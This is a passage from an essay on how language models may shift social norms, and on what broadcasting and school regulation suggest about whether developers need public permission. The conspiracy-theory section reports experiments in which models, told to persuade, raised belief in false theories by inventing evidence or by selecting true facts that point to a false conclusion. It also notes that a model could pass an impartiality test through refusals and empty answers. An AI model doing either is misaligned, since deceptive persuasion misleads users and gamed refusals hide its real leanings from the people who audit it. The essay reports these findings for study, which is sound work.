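The advice is the easiest part of the career default to measure. The developer could put the same dilemmas to each new version and record how far its answers lean. It could measure the effect on users by randomly giving some volunteers a version without the lean and surveying all the volunteers months later. Detecting so small a push would take thousands of people, which is a lot for a university but very few for a company with hundreds of millions of users. Li and colleagues warn that an average can hide a group that is doing badly, and that searching for such groups can produce false findings unless researchers design the search well.

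Someone would also have to survey people who don't use the model. Smuha would give this kind of work to public bodies, as in environmental law, where authorities collect and publish information about pollution whether or not any individual has shown harm.

Developers already publish some relevant measurements. Anthropic's *Values in the Wild* (2025) catalogued the values that Claude expressed in several hundred thousand anonymized conversations. A 2025 study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab randomly assigned nearly 1,000 people to different ways of using ChatGPT for four weeks and tracked their loneliness and emotional dependence. Neither study measured whether norms had changed in the wider population. Li and colleagues caution that finding nothing unacceptable in a sample of a system's answers does not show that the system is safe for years of use.

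Correcting a lean in a model's advice is harder than measuring it, because the developer has to decide what the advice should be instead. Matching the average opinion in each country would reinforce that country's existing norms, good or bad.

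## Telling harm from moral progress and from neutral drift

Anyone who corrects a model's lean, or calls its effect on a norm a loss, has to judge the new norm against the old one, and people judge with the norms they already hold. The House of Commons voted against abolishing the British slave trade in 1791, and Parliament did not abolish it until 1807. If chatbots had existed in the 1780s and had leaned slightly against slavery, many members of that House would have complained that the chatbots were corrupting public morals, while we would call the same change progress.

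People have also praised changes that we now condemn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Progress* recounts how Europeans judged other societies backward by European standards and used the idea of progress to justify colonial rule. If a model gives Nigerians more individualist advice than they would give each other, and its developer regards this as an improvement, the developer might be repeating that mistake.

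Jesse Prinz concludes that nobody can show one set of values to be morally better than another. In his view, apparent moral progress is only "moral conversion", because people approve of whatever values they have ended up with. Dale Jamieson starts from cases such as the abolition of slavery and the reduction of poverty, which utilitarians and their rivals can count as progress for their own reasons. But he concedes that this list may reflect a bias toward the liberal culture of his time. The Blog of the APA's *Vindicating Moral Progress* (2021) separates changes in moral attitudes from changes such as falling child mortality, which matter morally even if nobody's attitudes have changed. Changes in attitudes are harder to assess, because the people assessing them have moral attitudes too.

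Leaving aside who has the standing to decide, we can judge a change in norms by its content, how it came about, whether people could undo it, and whose ways of speaking and judging it displaces.

### Is the new norm better?

Peter Singer's *The Expanding Circle* (1981) gives a well-known account of what makes a norm better. Early human groups cared mainly about their own members. But people who reason about their own interests can see that, from an impartial point of view, those interests matter no more than anyone else's. Singer argues that this reasoning has widened the circle of those whose interests count, from the tribe toward all people and then to animals. He is a utilitarian, so for him a norm is better if it promotes overall well-being, with everyone's interests given equal consideration.

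Thomas Nagel thinks it would be a loss to reduce moral progress to one timeless principle. He accepts that anyone who reasoned well could always have seen that slavery was wrong. But he thinks people under feudalism could not have grasped the case for freedom of religion, because it depends on ideas about the individual and the state that had not yet developed. If Nagel is right, a developer that checks its model's influence against today's best principles could reject a change whose value nobody can see yet.

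Buchanan and Powell try to allow for this in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*. They focus on gains in inclusivity and count a return to tribal attitudes as regression, but they treat inclusivity as one of several types of progress. Another is "proper demoralization", in which people stop condemning something that was never wrong. Because people so often make mistakes about morality, Buchanan and Powell are wary of any account that defines in advance what counts as progress.

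A test of a norm's content, such as inclusivity, works best when the norm plainly excludes someone. The norm about partners and jobs is less clear. If people stop thinking a woman selfish for taking a post in another city, that looks like proper demoralization, because they have stopped condemning something that isn't wrong. If they start to think a nurse unserious for staying, they have begun to condemn something that isn't wrong. The same shift could easily do both, and inclusivity doesn't tell us how to weigh one against the other.

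### Did people change for reasons they would stand by?

Philip Kitcher's account of moral progress doesn't require deciding beforehand which norms are good. Moral inquiry starts when some people resent a situation, and a new norm is justified if everyone affected would endorse it in an ideal conversation, with full information and sympathy for one another. Progress is then "progress from" a problem, with no fixed goal. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) uses Kitcher's theory to examine the stronger idea that following a good method might itself be a form of progress, as well as a way to achieve it.

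Michele Moody-Adams also thinks we can recognize moral progress without knowing where it will end. According to Project Animal Freedom's *Moral Progress*, she describes progress in moral belief as a deeper understanding of a particular concept, such as fairness between partners. Calm discussion may not produce this understanding, because people often avoid learning what would trouble them. She therefore gives an important role to social movements, which can make it hard for people to stay ignorant.

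A chatbot conversation has little in common with a social movement or with Kitcher's ideal conversation. It is private, and the nurse has no part in it, although it may help change a norm she lives under. There was also no campaign for the change that she could oppose. But a chatbot can tell people things they didn't know, and Kitcher's conversation requires everyone to be well informed.

In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Bernard Williams proposed a different check, the critical theory test, for beliefs that help justify a powerful group's position. The test is whether people who hold such a belief would give it up if they properly understood how they came to hold it. Everyone's convictions have causes they didn't choose, such as their parents, and learning this need not shake them, but it is more disturbing to learn that a belief came from the people who benefit from it.

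Williams's question was about political power, but it also applies to a person who has come to value careers more after a year of using a chatbot. If they learned that the model favored careers because of an accident in its training data, they might keep their view. They would have more reason to reconsider if the company had trained the model that way to sell career coaching.

Many good changes would fail if we judged them by their process. Kwame Anthony Appiah argues that people widely believed the slave trade and Chinese footbinding to be wrong long before either ended, and that collective shame and honour finally ended them. Bicchieri found that information about health risks and arguments about bodily autonomy were ineffective in ending female genital cutting in Sudan. Shared expectations about chastity, beauty and parental love sustained the practice, and redefining those expectations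 was more effective. Another problem is that Kitcher's ideal conversation never takes place, so whoever applies the test has to guess what everyone would agree to, and may well guess their own opinion.

### Could the society change its mind?

If we might be wrong about which norms are better, we should keep the ability to correct them. The economist Friedrich Hayek wrote of human reason, "Its advances consist in finding out where it has been wrong." Correcting a norm requires people who remember the alternative or still live by it, and some way for them to be heard. If a model keeps reinforcing the norm, its developer must also be willing to retrain it.

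Models could make norms harder to change without introducing new ones. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) suggests that the feedback loop through training data might preserve today's norms, although it leaves open the overall effect of language models on cultural diversity. The status quo bias in chatbots' policy advice could have a similar effect. A bad norm would then survive when people would otherwise have dropped it, and surveys of changing opinions would not detect this harm.

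A reversible change can still do a lot of damage before anyone reverses it, and some changes, such as the abolition of slavery, ought to be hard to undo. In *Evolution and the Possibility of Moral Progress*, another chapter of their book, Buchanan and Powell argue that human nature can help or hinder moral progress, depending on the environment, so even large gains may need protection. People's freedom to question a norm and their knowledge of the alternatives seem worth preserving, and a society can preserve both while still holding firmly to the norm.

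### Whose ways of speaking and judging disappear?

Even if a change looks harmless on average, one group may bear most of the loss. Sourati and colleagues argue that language models pull people toward the norms of English-speaking countries, the richer parts of the world and better-off people, rather than toward a neutral middle. Their review cites a study in which college application essays written by models disproportionately resembled those of affluent applicants, and another in which voice assistants led people to soften their accents.

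This kind of loss can occur even if nobody's message changes. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that a more uniform writing style could hide clues about a writer's identity, personality or mental health. A friend might miss signs of depression in a message that a model has made cheerful and fluent, which would harm the person who is depressed.

But some norms deserve to disappear. A rule against losing any group's norms would protect the belief, held in some cultures, that a daughter must marry whomever her father chooses. To decide which losses matter, we have to go back to judging the content of the norms, or ask the daughters and others affected by them.

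### Three changes compared

The table applies all four tests to the spread of a fashionable word such as "delve", a fall in belief in a conspiracy theory, and a shift from social toward personal values.

| Test | A word spreads | Fewer people believe a conspiracy theory | Personal values gain on social ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Neither better nor worse | Better, if the theory is false | Disputed |
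| Process | Few people could give a reason | Depends on how sound and how complete the evidence was | Unclear whether people would endorse it |
| Reversibility | Easy to reverse | Reversible while people still listen to new evidence | Gone within minutes in one experiment, unknown for a whole society |
| Distribution | Regional styles may lose ground | Believers lose a view, some of them after real mistreatment by officials | Family-centred cultures have most to lose |

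The word comes closest to neutral drift. Hardly anyone adopts a word after weighing the reasons for it, so a strict test of process would count its spread as a failure. The test seems wrong here, because people don't need good reasons for everything they copy. Process matters more when more is at stake. The distribution of the change could still be a concern if hundreds of such individually harmless words displaced the vocabulary of, say, Indian English.

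The shift in values is much harder to classify. In the experiment with ten-minute conversations, people gave more weight to achievement and power, while their stated concern for others fell only a little. Singer would want to know how the people around them fared. A little more ambition may be good for someone who has always had to put her family first, but her elderly parents may lose the help they were counting on. The process test could help somewhat. Researchers could tell participants which way the conversation had moved them and ask whether they stand by the change. If most did not, that would count against the model's influence, whatever one thinks of ambition.

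### Whether models favour true beliefs

The fall in conspiracy belief looks like clear progress. If a model's influence always favoured the truth, there would be less reason to worry about it, at least on questions of fact. Costello and colleagues tested whether it does in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, in which models argued for or against conspiracy theories that the participants were unsure about.

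In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against. The standard version of GPT-4o had similar effects, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false, so arguing for the truth had no clear advantage on average. The experiments had no group without a persuasive conversation, but this matters little to the comparison because participants started near the middle of the scale and the researchers randomly assigned which side the model took.

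People could not tell from the conversation that the model was misleading them. Those who heard the case for a conspiracy theory rated the arguments as stronger (4.11 out of 5) than those who heard the case against it (3.84), and said they had learned more new information. This is a serious problem for any test that only requires people to have reasons they can inspect, because these participants had such reasons and found them convincing.

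Williams's question works better. After the conversation in the first experiment, the researchers told the misled participants what had happened and had another model rebut the false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. In the fourth experiment, the researchers also followed the arguments against conspiracy theories with a correction, but the effect of those arguments survived. So people who learned how a model had persuaded them gave up the belief it had encouraged but kept the doubts it had raised about conspiracy theories. This only approximates Williams's test, because participants received new evidence as well as the history of their belief.

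In the third experiment, the researchers instructed standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its arguments for a conspiracy theory now raised belief by only 4.6 points, while its arguments against one still lowered belief by 11. Part of the improvement came from the 15% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory as instructed, and often ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, its arguments had about 64% of their earlier effect, mostly because it selected true facts that suggested a false conclusion, which Costello and colleagues call paltering.

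Paltering matters for the couples too. Everything a model tells them about salaries and promotions may be correct, but its choice of facts may still favour taking the job. Instructing the model to be accurate would not remove that bias.

The fourth experiment tested the standard versions of four leading models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in a theory by 16 to 23 points when told to promote it. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points. How much a model's persuasion favours the truth therefore depends on its developer's decisions. These results all come from models instructed to persuade, and an ordinary user's question contains no such instruction.

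Even a model that always argues against conspiracy theories would sometimes mislead people, because some of the theories are true. In the summer of 1972, for example, it would have argued that the White House had nothing to hide about the Watergate burglary.

### What would have changed anyway

The potential loss also depends on how easily a culture becomes uniform. Alberto Acerbi, a cognitive anthropologist at the University of Trento, is fairly optimistic. Liu (2026) reports his point in *AI与人*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, that new cultures have kept emerging on a smaller scale even though globalization has reduced the number of languages. Liu attributes this resilience to people's desire to be distinctive, which grows when they worry that others will mistake their writing for a machine's.

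*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) argues, less hopefully, that relying on generative AI can reduce the variety among people, which could slow cumulative cultural evolution, the process by which each generation builds on what earlier ones worked out. Acerbi's point is a good reason to doubt that everyone will end up speaking and thinking alike. It is less comforting to people whose language is dying, since a new online subculture elsewhere doesn't replace it. Globalization may also be an imperfect guide to the effects of language models, because it never gave a billion people the same private adviser.

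Norms and languages were changing long before chatbots, and a fair comparison has to allow for this. Sourati and colleagues note that global communication technologies had already been reducing the variety of language and thought. Some change needs no cause except chance. Suppose that N people each copy a custom from someone picked at random, and that a share p of them currently follow it. After one round of copying, the share typically moves up or down by

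√(p · (1 − p) / N)

Biologists use the same formula for gene variants that neither help nor harm. With p at 50% and a million people of equal influence, the typical move is 0.05 percentage points. If only a thousand well-known people copy one another and everyone else follows them, N is in effect 1,000 and the typical move is 1.6 points. A rise from 50% to 52%, as in the example of the couples, could hardly be chance in the first case but would be unremarkable in the second. Drift in this statistical sense describes only how a change happened, so a custom that spreads by luck can still hurt people.

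To separate a model's effect from other causes, researchers could compare places over the same years:

effect of the model = change where many people use it − change where few do

Suppose the share of people who approve of moving for a job rises from 50% to 58% in towns where many people use the model, and from 50% to 56% in towns where few do. The model's effect is then 2 points, and the other 6 would have happened anyway. This assumes that the norm doesn't spread between the towns and that both sets of towns would otherwise have changed equally. The second assumption is doubtful if the towns with more users are also younger and richer.

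The right baseline depends on what we want to decide. To find out whether chatbots leave people better off, we should compare chatbots with what people would otherwise consult, such as a search engine, a magazine or an ambitious relative. To judge a developer's choice of default, we should compare its model with the same model trained differently. A model's advice may lean toward careers less than the relative's would, even if the developer could easily have removed that lean.

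## Broadcasting rules and school curricula as precedents

Television and schools reached whole populations long before chatbots existed, and in most countries both need some form of public permission to operate. Researchers have measured how much both can change attitudes and behaviour, and courts and legislatures have argued for decades about who may control them and within what limits. Anyone who thinks a developer needs permission to influence norms can use these two cases for comparison.

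### Television and family life

In rural India, cable television usually arrives when a local entrepreneur buys a satellite dish and charges the neighbours for a connection. The popular soap operas were set in cities, and their heroines often worked outside the home, controlled money and had fewer children than village women. *The Power of TV* (Jensen and Oster, 2007) uses surveys of women in 2,700 households between 2001 and 2003, when 21 of the 180 villages in the sample got cable. It compares how the same women's answers changed over time in villages that got cable and in villages that did not.

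After cable arrived, women were less likely to say that a husband may beat his wife or that they wanted their next child to be a boy. They also reported more say in household decisions. More girls enrolled in school, and fertility fell. Within two years, the gap between rural and urban areas shrank by 45 to 70%. Between the first two surveys, attitudes had not changed faster in villages that got cable before the third survey than in other villages, which makes it less likely that cable simply followed changes already under way.

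Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reproduced most of these results from the same data, but found no effect on women without any education, who made up 53.8% of the sample. They also found that Jensen and Oster had misdescribed one of the six questions about beating. Jensen and Oster described it as being about a wife whose family failed to provide expected jewellery, but interviewers had asked about a wife who misused household money. Without that question, the fall in acceptance of beating was smaller and only marginally significant. They add that the sample was too small to detect modest effects reliably, so some of the significant results may be false positives. Television probably changed some women's attitudes, but the size of the change is much less certain than it seemed from the original figures.

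Jensen and Oster acknowledge that women may have learned from television which answers an interviewer would approve of, without changing their own views. Even such learning would affect norms, because it would change normative expectations.

The Brazilian evidence covers a whole country over two decades. The network Rede Globo produces nearly all of Brazil's evening soap operas, or novelas, which typically draw 60 to 80 million viewers. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2008) examined 115 novelas from 1965 to 1999. Of the main female characters aged 50 or under, 72% had no children and 21% had one. At the birth rates of 1970, the average Brazilian woman would have had nearly six children.

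Globo's signal reached different areas in different years, so the researchers could compare births before and after it arrived. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Brazilian soap operas shown to impact social behaviors* reports that the signal lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by 0.6 percentage points. This was about 6% of the average chance, and comparable to the effect of two more years of schooling. The effect was largest among poorer women and those aged 35 to 44, and was not significant among women under 25. Television seems to have led women to stop having children at a younger age rather than to start later.

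Several results suggest that the stories themselves influenced viewers, not just the time spent watching television. In areas that received Globo, there was a 33% chance that the 20 most popular baby names included the name of a current novela character, compared with 8.5% elsewhere. The arrival of a rival network that showed mostly imported programmes had no significant effect on births. Globo's effect was also stronger for women close in age to that year's heroines.

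An effect of 0.6 percentage points means about 6,000 fewer births a year among a million women, and no one could say which births would otherwise have happened. It explains only a small part of the decline in Brazil's fertility rate, which halved between 1970 and 1991. The comparison covers all women in an area, whether or not they watched, so it includes any influence that passed from viewers to their neighbours. Research on chatbots still lacks a comparison of this kind.

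Globo had official permission to broadcast, but nobody had authorized it to change family size. According to La Ferrara and colleagues, the military government favoured the network because it wanted to integrate the country and control political information. The government had no policy of reducing births and was more interested in populating remote areas, and for a time advertising contraceptives was even illegal. Some of Globo's writers opposed the regime and used their plots to spread ideas such as women's independence. A licence can therefore authorize a source of influence without authorizing the changes in norms that follow.

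### A new politics textbook

The Chinese government, by contrast, set out to change students' views. Between 2004 and 2010, it introduced a new high-school politics curriculum province by province. Each province switched with a single entering class, so students who started a year apart studied different textbooks. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, surveyed nearly 2,000 students at Peking University and estimated the effect with the equation

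attitude = cohort effect + province effect + β · (new curriculum) + individual differences

The cohort effect accounts for changes across China from one year's students to the next, and the province effect accounts for lasting differences between provinces. With both accounted for, β measures the extra change among students who had the new book.

Where the curriculum changed attitudes, it moved them by about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. Students trusted government officials more, saw China as more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets. The increase in trust did not extend to banks, charities or people in general. The effects also appeared in older students, who had been out of school longer.

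Cantoni and colleagues also calculated persuasion rates, the share of people who adopted a view because of the curriculum among those who would not otherwise have held it. The median rate was 8%. At that rate, if 40 of 100 students would have rejected a view after studying the old book, about three of those 40 would accept it after the new one. In earlier research, the persuasion rate for the American channel Fox News was roughly 3 to 8%.

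The government did not get everything it wanted. Students' sense of national identity did not change significantly, and their support for protecting the environment moved slightly away from the government's goal. The sample also came from one elite university, so other students may have reacted differently. Still, many of these students' views shifted even though the students had internet access and knew that the Communist Party had a political interest in what they learned.

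The successful shifts are three to six times as large as the shift of 0.034 standard deviations in the eight-week experiment with a covert chatbot. But the students spent three years on the curriculum and took exams on it, so the study is better evidence of what a sustained, compulsory source can do than of what a chatbot does now. It also shows why official approval alone can't make such influence legitimate, since students and their parents had no free election in which to reject the government that approved the book.

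### Why broadcasters need a licence

The original reason for licensing broadcasters was that two radio stations on the same frequency drown each other out. US laws of 1927 and 1934 therefore reserved the airwaves for licence holders. Congress told the regulator, now the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), to grant licences only where they served the public interest.

In 1949 the FCC set out what became known as the fairness doctrine. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Fairness Doctrine*, it required stations to devote a reasonable amount of time to controversial issues of public importance and to give opposing views a fair hearing. Later rules gave the right to reply on air to people a station had attacked and to candidates whose rival it had endorsed.

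An on-air personal attack led to *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969). A preacher on a Pennsylvania radio station had accused the writer Fred Cook of working for a Communist-affiliated publication, and the station refused to give Cook time to reply. The U.S. Supreme Court sided with the FCC. The justices reasoned that if a hundred people want licences and there are ten frequencies, no one can have a constitutional right to a licence, and the government may require licence holders to act as a "proxy or fiduciary" for the rest of the community. They concluded that the rights of viewers and listeners outweigh those of broadcasters. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. Federal Communications Commission* notes that the ruling did not explicitly uphold the whole fairness doctrine, although a 1984 case seemed to assume that it had.

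The justices' other reason for allowing such rules was broadcasting's reach. They compared a station to a truck with a loudspeaker, which a city may restrict because it can drown out everyone else. They also worried that without the rules, a few owners and networks could decide which opinions the public heard. They described a right that belongs to the public collectively, so the nurse who turned down a promotion could appeal to a right of this kind even if she had never owned a radio.

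### Chilled speech and political pressure

By 1985, the FCC had concluded that the doctrine was suppressing speech. It usually acted against stations for leaving out a view (the second duty) and rarely for ignoring an issue (the first), so a cautious station could protect itself by avoiding controversy. The FCC collected examples of stations that had dropped planned programmes for fear of complaints, and in 1987 it stopped enforcing the doctrine. It argued that the public now had many more sources, and that officials should not judge which views deserved airtime. The Congressional Research Service points out that no court has reviewed the FCC's constitutional reasoning, so it is unclear whether a new fairness doctrine would survive a challenge.

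In *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?*, Hazlett and Sosa (1997) describe the duty to give opponents free airtime as a tax on controversial speech. As this account predicts, radio stations carried far more news and talk after deregulation. Some of the growth would probably have happened anyway, because AM stations were losing music listeners to FM and needed something else to offer. Much of the new talk was one-sided, so listeners to any one station may have heard more about politics but a narrower range of opinion.

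The other objection is that politicians will use the rules against their critics. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute recounts four historical cases, including the Roosevelt administration's attempt to keep newspapers that opposed the New Deal out of radio, and abuses of the fairness doctrine by both parties. Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, reported in 1976 that even Cook's complaint in *Red Lion* had been part of a Democratic campaign against right-wing radio.

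The risk that officials will use broadcasting rules to punish critics has outlasted the fairness doctrine. In April 2026, the FCC began an early review of the licences of eight ABC-owned local stations. Noveck (2026), in *FCC chairman defends actions against ABC*, reports that the agency cited the company's diversity practices, while ABC called the review retaliation for programmes that the Trump administration disliked. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, defended the agency's actions by arguing, much as the *Red Lion* ruling did, that broadcasters get free use of valuable airwaves and must serve the public interest in return. Carr also suggested that ABC's decision not to broadcast a speech by the president could count against it at licence renewal (Reason, *Brendan Carr says ABC's refusal to air a Trump speech could affect*, 2026).

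In October, weeks before the midterm elections, ABC's lawyer told a federal judge that the FCC's review was already affecting editorial decisions, according to PBS News' *ABC and Trump's FCC battle in federal court over free speech* (2026). An appeals court later blocked the review with an injunction. Butts (2026) reports in *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss* that Carr continued to contest the injunction. Courts can restrain a regulator, but a broadcaster may have changed its programmes long before they do.

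### Impartiality in Britain and distance from the state in Germany

The Communications Act 2003 still requires British broadcasters, but not newspapers, to show "due impartiality" in news and in programmes about political controversy or current public policy. "Due" means appropriate to the subject, so a programme about vaccines need not give equal time to someone who believes they contain microchips. In 2024 Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the rule, fined the channel GB News £100,000 over an hour-long programme in which the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, took audience questions without enough challenge or enough time for other views.

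The due impartiality rule covers recognized political disputes, a much narrower category than influence on norms. It would not normally apply to a drama in which every admirable woman has a career and no children, yet the Brazilian evidence suggests that such dramas can change how people live.

The BBC also needs a royal charter, which the monarch grants on ministers' advice. The charter sets out the BBC's public mission and guarantees its editorial independence. Each charter expires, so the country can regularly reconsider the arrangement, but this also gives the government of the day some power over a broadcaster that reports on it. The current charter runs until the end of 2027, and the government is reviewing what should follow, including how to fund the BBC.

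Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has developed detailed rules for regulating broadcasting while keeping it independent. In 1961 it stopped Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's plan for a television company under federal control, and held that neither the state nor any one social group may dominate broadcasting. In 1981 it ruled that legislatures must also secure a range of opinion in private broadcasting, even if frequencies stop being scarce. The court justifies this regulation by broadcasting's wide reach, immediacy and power of suggestion. In a 2018 licence fee case, it argued that broadcasters required to present varied views become more important when online services select material to suit each user's inclinations.

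Councils of politicians and representatives from churches, trade unions, employers and other groups supervise Germany's public broadcasters. In 2009, politicians helped to block a new contract for the chief editor of the broadcaster ZDF. The Constitutional Court responded in 2014 by limiting politicians and others close to the state to a third of the seats on ZDF's supervisory bodies. The limit is somewhat arbitrary, but anyone can check whether it is met, which they could not do with a requirement of "independence" alone.

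### Who decides what schools teach

Schools influence norms more openly than broadcasters do. In most democracies, elected governments or school boards decide what state schools teach, and voters can replace them. Courts have set limits on how a majority may use this power.

In *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), the US Supreme Court struck down, by six votes to three, a rule that required pupils to salute the flag. Children of Jehovah's Witnesses, who regarded the salute as idolatry, had faced expulsion if they refused. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that "no official, high or petty, can prescribe what shall be orthodox in politics". He accepted that a school may teach history and encourage patriotism, but held that it may not make a child profess a belief.

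The European Court of Human Rights set a standard for how schools teach in *Kjeldsen, Busk Madsen and Pedersen v. Denmark* (1976). Denmark had made sex education part of ordinary lessons in state schools, and three couples objected on religious and moral grounds. The judges ruled against them, six to one. They held that a state may teach subjects that touch on parents' convictions as long as it conveys information in an "objective, critical and pluralistic manner" and does not try to indoctrinate. They also counted it in Denmark's favour that parents could choose private schools, which the state heavily subsidized, or teach their children at home.

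A later Norwegian case shows how an opt-out can fail in practice. Norway had a compulsory school subject on religion and ethics that gave most weight to Christianity, but parents could withdraw their children from parts of it. In *Folgerø v. Norway* (2007), the European court found by nine votes to eight that this partial opt-out was not enough. Parents would have needed to follow the lesson plans closely to know what to object to, and might have had to reveal their own convictions to explain their objections.

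American parents won a stronger right in *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025). Schools in Montgomery County, Maryland, had added storybooks with gay and transgender characters to their English lessons. They at first let parents withdraw their children, but later stopped, partly because they found the withdrawals too disruptive. Muslim and Christian parents sued, and the Supreme Court ordered the schools to notify them in advance and excuse their children while the case continued. The three dissenting justices warned that schools could not run if every parent could demand notice of any lesson that might conflict with their faith. The ruling rests on religious freedom, so it doesn't help parents whose objections are secular.

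### Democratic authority and its critics

The philosopher Amy Gutmann gives the best-known defence of letting a society shape its future members in this way, which she calls "conscious social reproduction" in *Democratic Education* (1987). Every generation will influence the values of the next, so the question is who should decide how. Gutmann rejects giving all the authority to the state, to parents or to professional educators, because each would impose its own idea of a good life. She argues that citizens should share the authority and debate how to use it, even though they will sometimes choose badly.

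Gutmann sets two limits on what the majority may decide about education. Nonrepression forbids using education to stop people from thinking critically about different ways of life, and nondiscrimination forbids excluding any child from a good education. Gutmann applies both principles to parents too, so a family can't demand that a school keep its children ignorant of how other people live.

Defenders of parental rights reply that teaching children to examine every way of life critically isn't neutral, because it favours some ways of life over others. A family that prizes obedience to tradition may lose something in a school that teaches this way, even if no teacher criticizes its beliefs. In *On Educating Children* (1996), the legal scholar Stephen Gilles argues that parents usually care more about their children than officials do, and that leaving most decisions to parents protects a variety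 of values from the majority.

*Mozert v. Hawkins County*, a case from the 1980s, shows how ordinary the disputed material can be. Fundamentalist Christian parents in Tennessee objected to a series of school readers. One of their examples was a story in which a boy cooks while a girl reads to him. The court ruled against them, and Gutmann has defended its decision. The parents were surely right that such a story conveys a norm about men and women, but so does every alternative, including a reader in which only girls cook.

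The same is true of a chatbot's advice about the job offer, since every answer assumes something about what couples owe each other. If Gutmann is right, a society may deliberately influence such assumptions, provided that its members share the authority to do so and respect the two limits. A developer that sets a default by itself meets none of Gutmann's conditions for sharing authority. The parental-rights reply does not support the developer either, because it rests on parents' care for and knowledge of a particular child, which a developer lacks.

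### How language models differ

The table compares the three institutions on the points that matter most for permission.

| | Broadcasting | State schools | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Few frequencies, at least originally | One official curriculum | No physical limit, but leading models are very expensive to build |
| Public record | Anyone can listen | Anyone can read the textbook | Users see only their own conversations |
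| Compulsion | None | Attendance and exams | Usually none |
| Exit | Another station | Private school, home teaching or an opt-out, where the law allows | Another model, which may lean the same way |
| Borders | Mostly national | National or local | One model serves many countries |

Scarcity is the weakest argument for licensing chatbots, because a new model doesn't displace an existing one the way a new station can when broadcast frequencies are limited. Only a few companies lead the market, but similar concentration in the press was not enough for the US Supreme Court to uphold a Florida law that gave political candidates a right of reply in newspapers. The court struck the law down in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), even though its defenders had shown that a handful of owners controlled much of the press.

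The German court's argument from reach and suggestion applies more easily to chatbots. A chatbot can have as large an audience as a television network, and it can answer each person's doubts. But the covert-chatbot experiment found a small effect, so a legislature could not simply assume that chatbots influence norms as much as television does.

The most important difference may be that chatbots leave no public record. Cantoni and colleagues compared the Chinese textbooks and found the word "election" twice in the old one and 120 times in the new one. A parent or a rival politician could have made the same count. A chatbot's users have no shared text to check, and the model's mirroring of their views may leave critics on opposite sides each thinking that it agrees with them.

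Schools are a poor precedent for influence on adults because schooling is compulsory. Gutmann's defence depends on the fact that children need an education before they can judge ways of life for themselves, so someone has to choose for them. Adults don't need anyone to choose for them, so a legislature's authority to set a curriculum for children doesn't allow it to set one for adults through their chatbots. The precedent is closer when a child uses a chatbot, especially if a school requires it. Parents could then reasonably ask for the notice and alternatives that courts have required of schools.

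People can choose not to use a chatbot, but they still live among people who do. Similarly, the Danish couples could move their children to a private school, but the children would still grow up among people whom the state schools had taught. Voluntary use is therefore a weaker reason than it may seem for chatbots to need less permission than schools.

Language models are used across national borders, a difficulty that older institutions largely avoided. The Danish parliament made the rules for Danish schools, and the people affected could vote it out. When a Californian company changes a model's default, it can affect couples in Lagos and Osaka who have no vote in California. The European Union's television rules are a partial precedent. They allow a broadcaster that complies with its home country's law to transmit to other member states. This works because member states agree on minimum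 standards and can bring disputes to a common court. Without such an agreement, home-country rules for language models would leave much of the world dependent on American and Chinese regulators.

### Which safeguards could carry over

Auditing transfers best to language models, and in one respect it would be easier than for television. An auditor can put the same question to a model thousands of times, with one detail changed, without reading any user's conversations. Nobody can rerun a broadcast that way. Suppose the auditor asks about the job offer a thousand times with the woman holding the offer and a thousand times with the man. If the model treats them alike, chance will rarely produce a gap of more than about four and a half percentage points in how often it recommends going. A larger gap would be evidence of unequal treatment, which the auditor could find without deciding how much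 any couple should value careers.

A general impartiality duty would be harder to apply. For recognized controversies such as abortion, it could work roughly as it does in British broadcasting, and requiring only "due" impartiality would let the model reject plain falsehoods. It would probably miss bias in advice about jobs and marriage, because few people think of that advice as taking sides. The American experience also suggests that a developer might comply by making its model avoid difficult subjects. A regulator should therefore count refusals and empty answers as well as one-sided ones, because otherwise a model could pass the test with unhelpful answers.

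Opt-outs can protect users from influence they don't want. For example, a setting could make the model list considerations without recommending anything. But users would face the same problem as the Norwegian parents if they had to work out for themselves which leanings to switch off, so the developer would have to describe the model's leanings in plain terms. People who don't use the model would benefit only if enough users chose the setting.

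An independent board could oversee the tests and publish the results. The German limit on politicians would be worth copying, with a matching limit on people who have financial ties to the developer. Filling the remaining seats would be much harder, because churches and trade unions can plausibly speak for large parts of German society, but no comparable set of organizations exists for a model's users and bystanders around the world.

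The right of reply and equal time would not work for chatbots, because they have no common audience. Fred Cook could answer on the same station and expect to reach many of the same listeners. A chatbot's critic has no equivalent, and adding the critic's statement to millions of private conversations would be intrusive and probably ineffective.

Licensing models according to the values they express would be the most dangerous precedent to copy. The government could grant or refuse renewal, and the dispute over ABC shows how it can use a vague public-interest standard to threaten a critic. Viewers and journalists can see when a television station changes its programmes under pressure. If a developer adjusted its model's advice to please an official, users might never notice, because the change could reach them in private conversations.

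## Whether shared culture is a commons that needs public permission to reshape

A broadcaster needs a licence partly because it uses a public frequency. A chatbot doesn't use one, but it may change the shared words, examples and moral ideas that people use to explain themselves to one another. If these form a commons, a resource that many people use and none of them owns alone, there is a simple argument that developers need permission to reshape it.

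1. People need a shared stock of language and moral ideas to understand one another and decide how to live.
2. Nobody owns this stock.
3. Reshaping it on a large scale changes it for everyone who shares it.
4. Anyone who changes a common resource for everyone needs the permission of those who share it.
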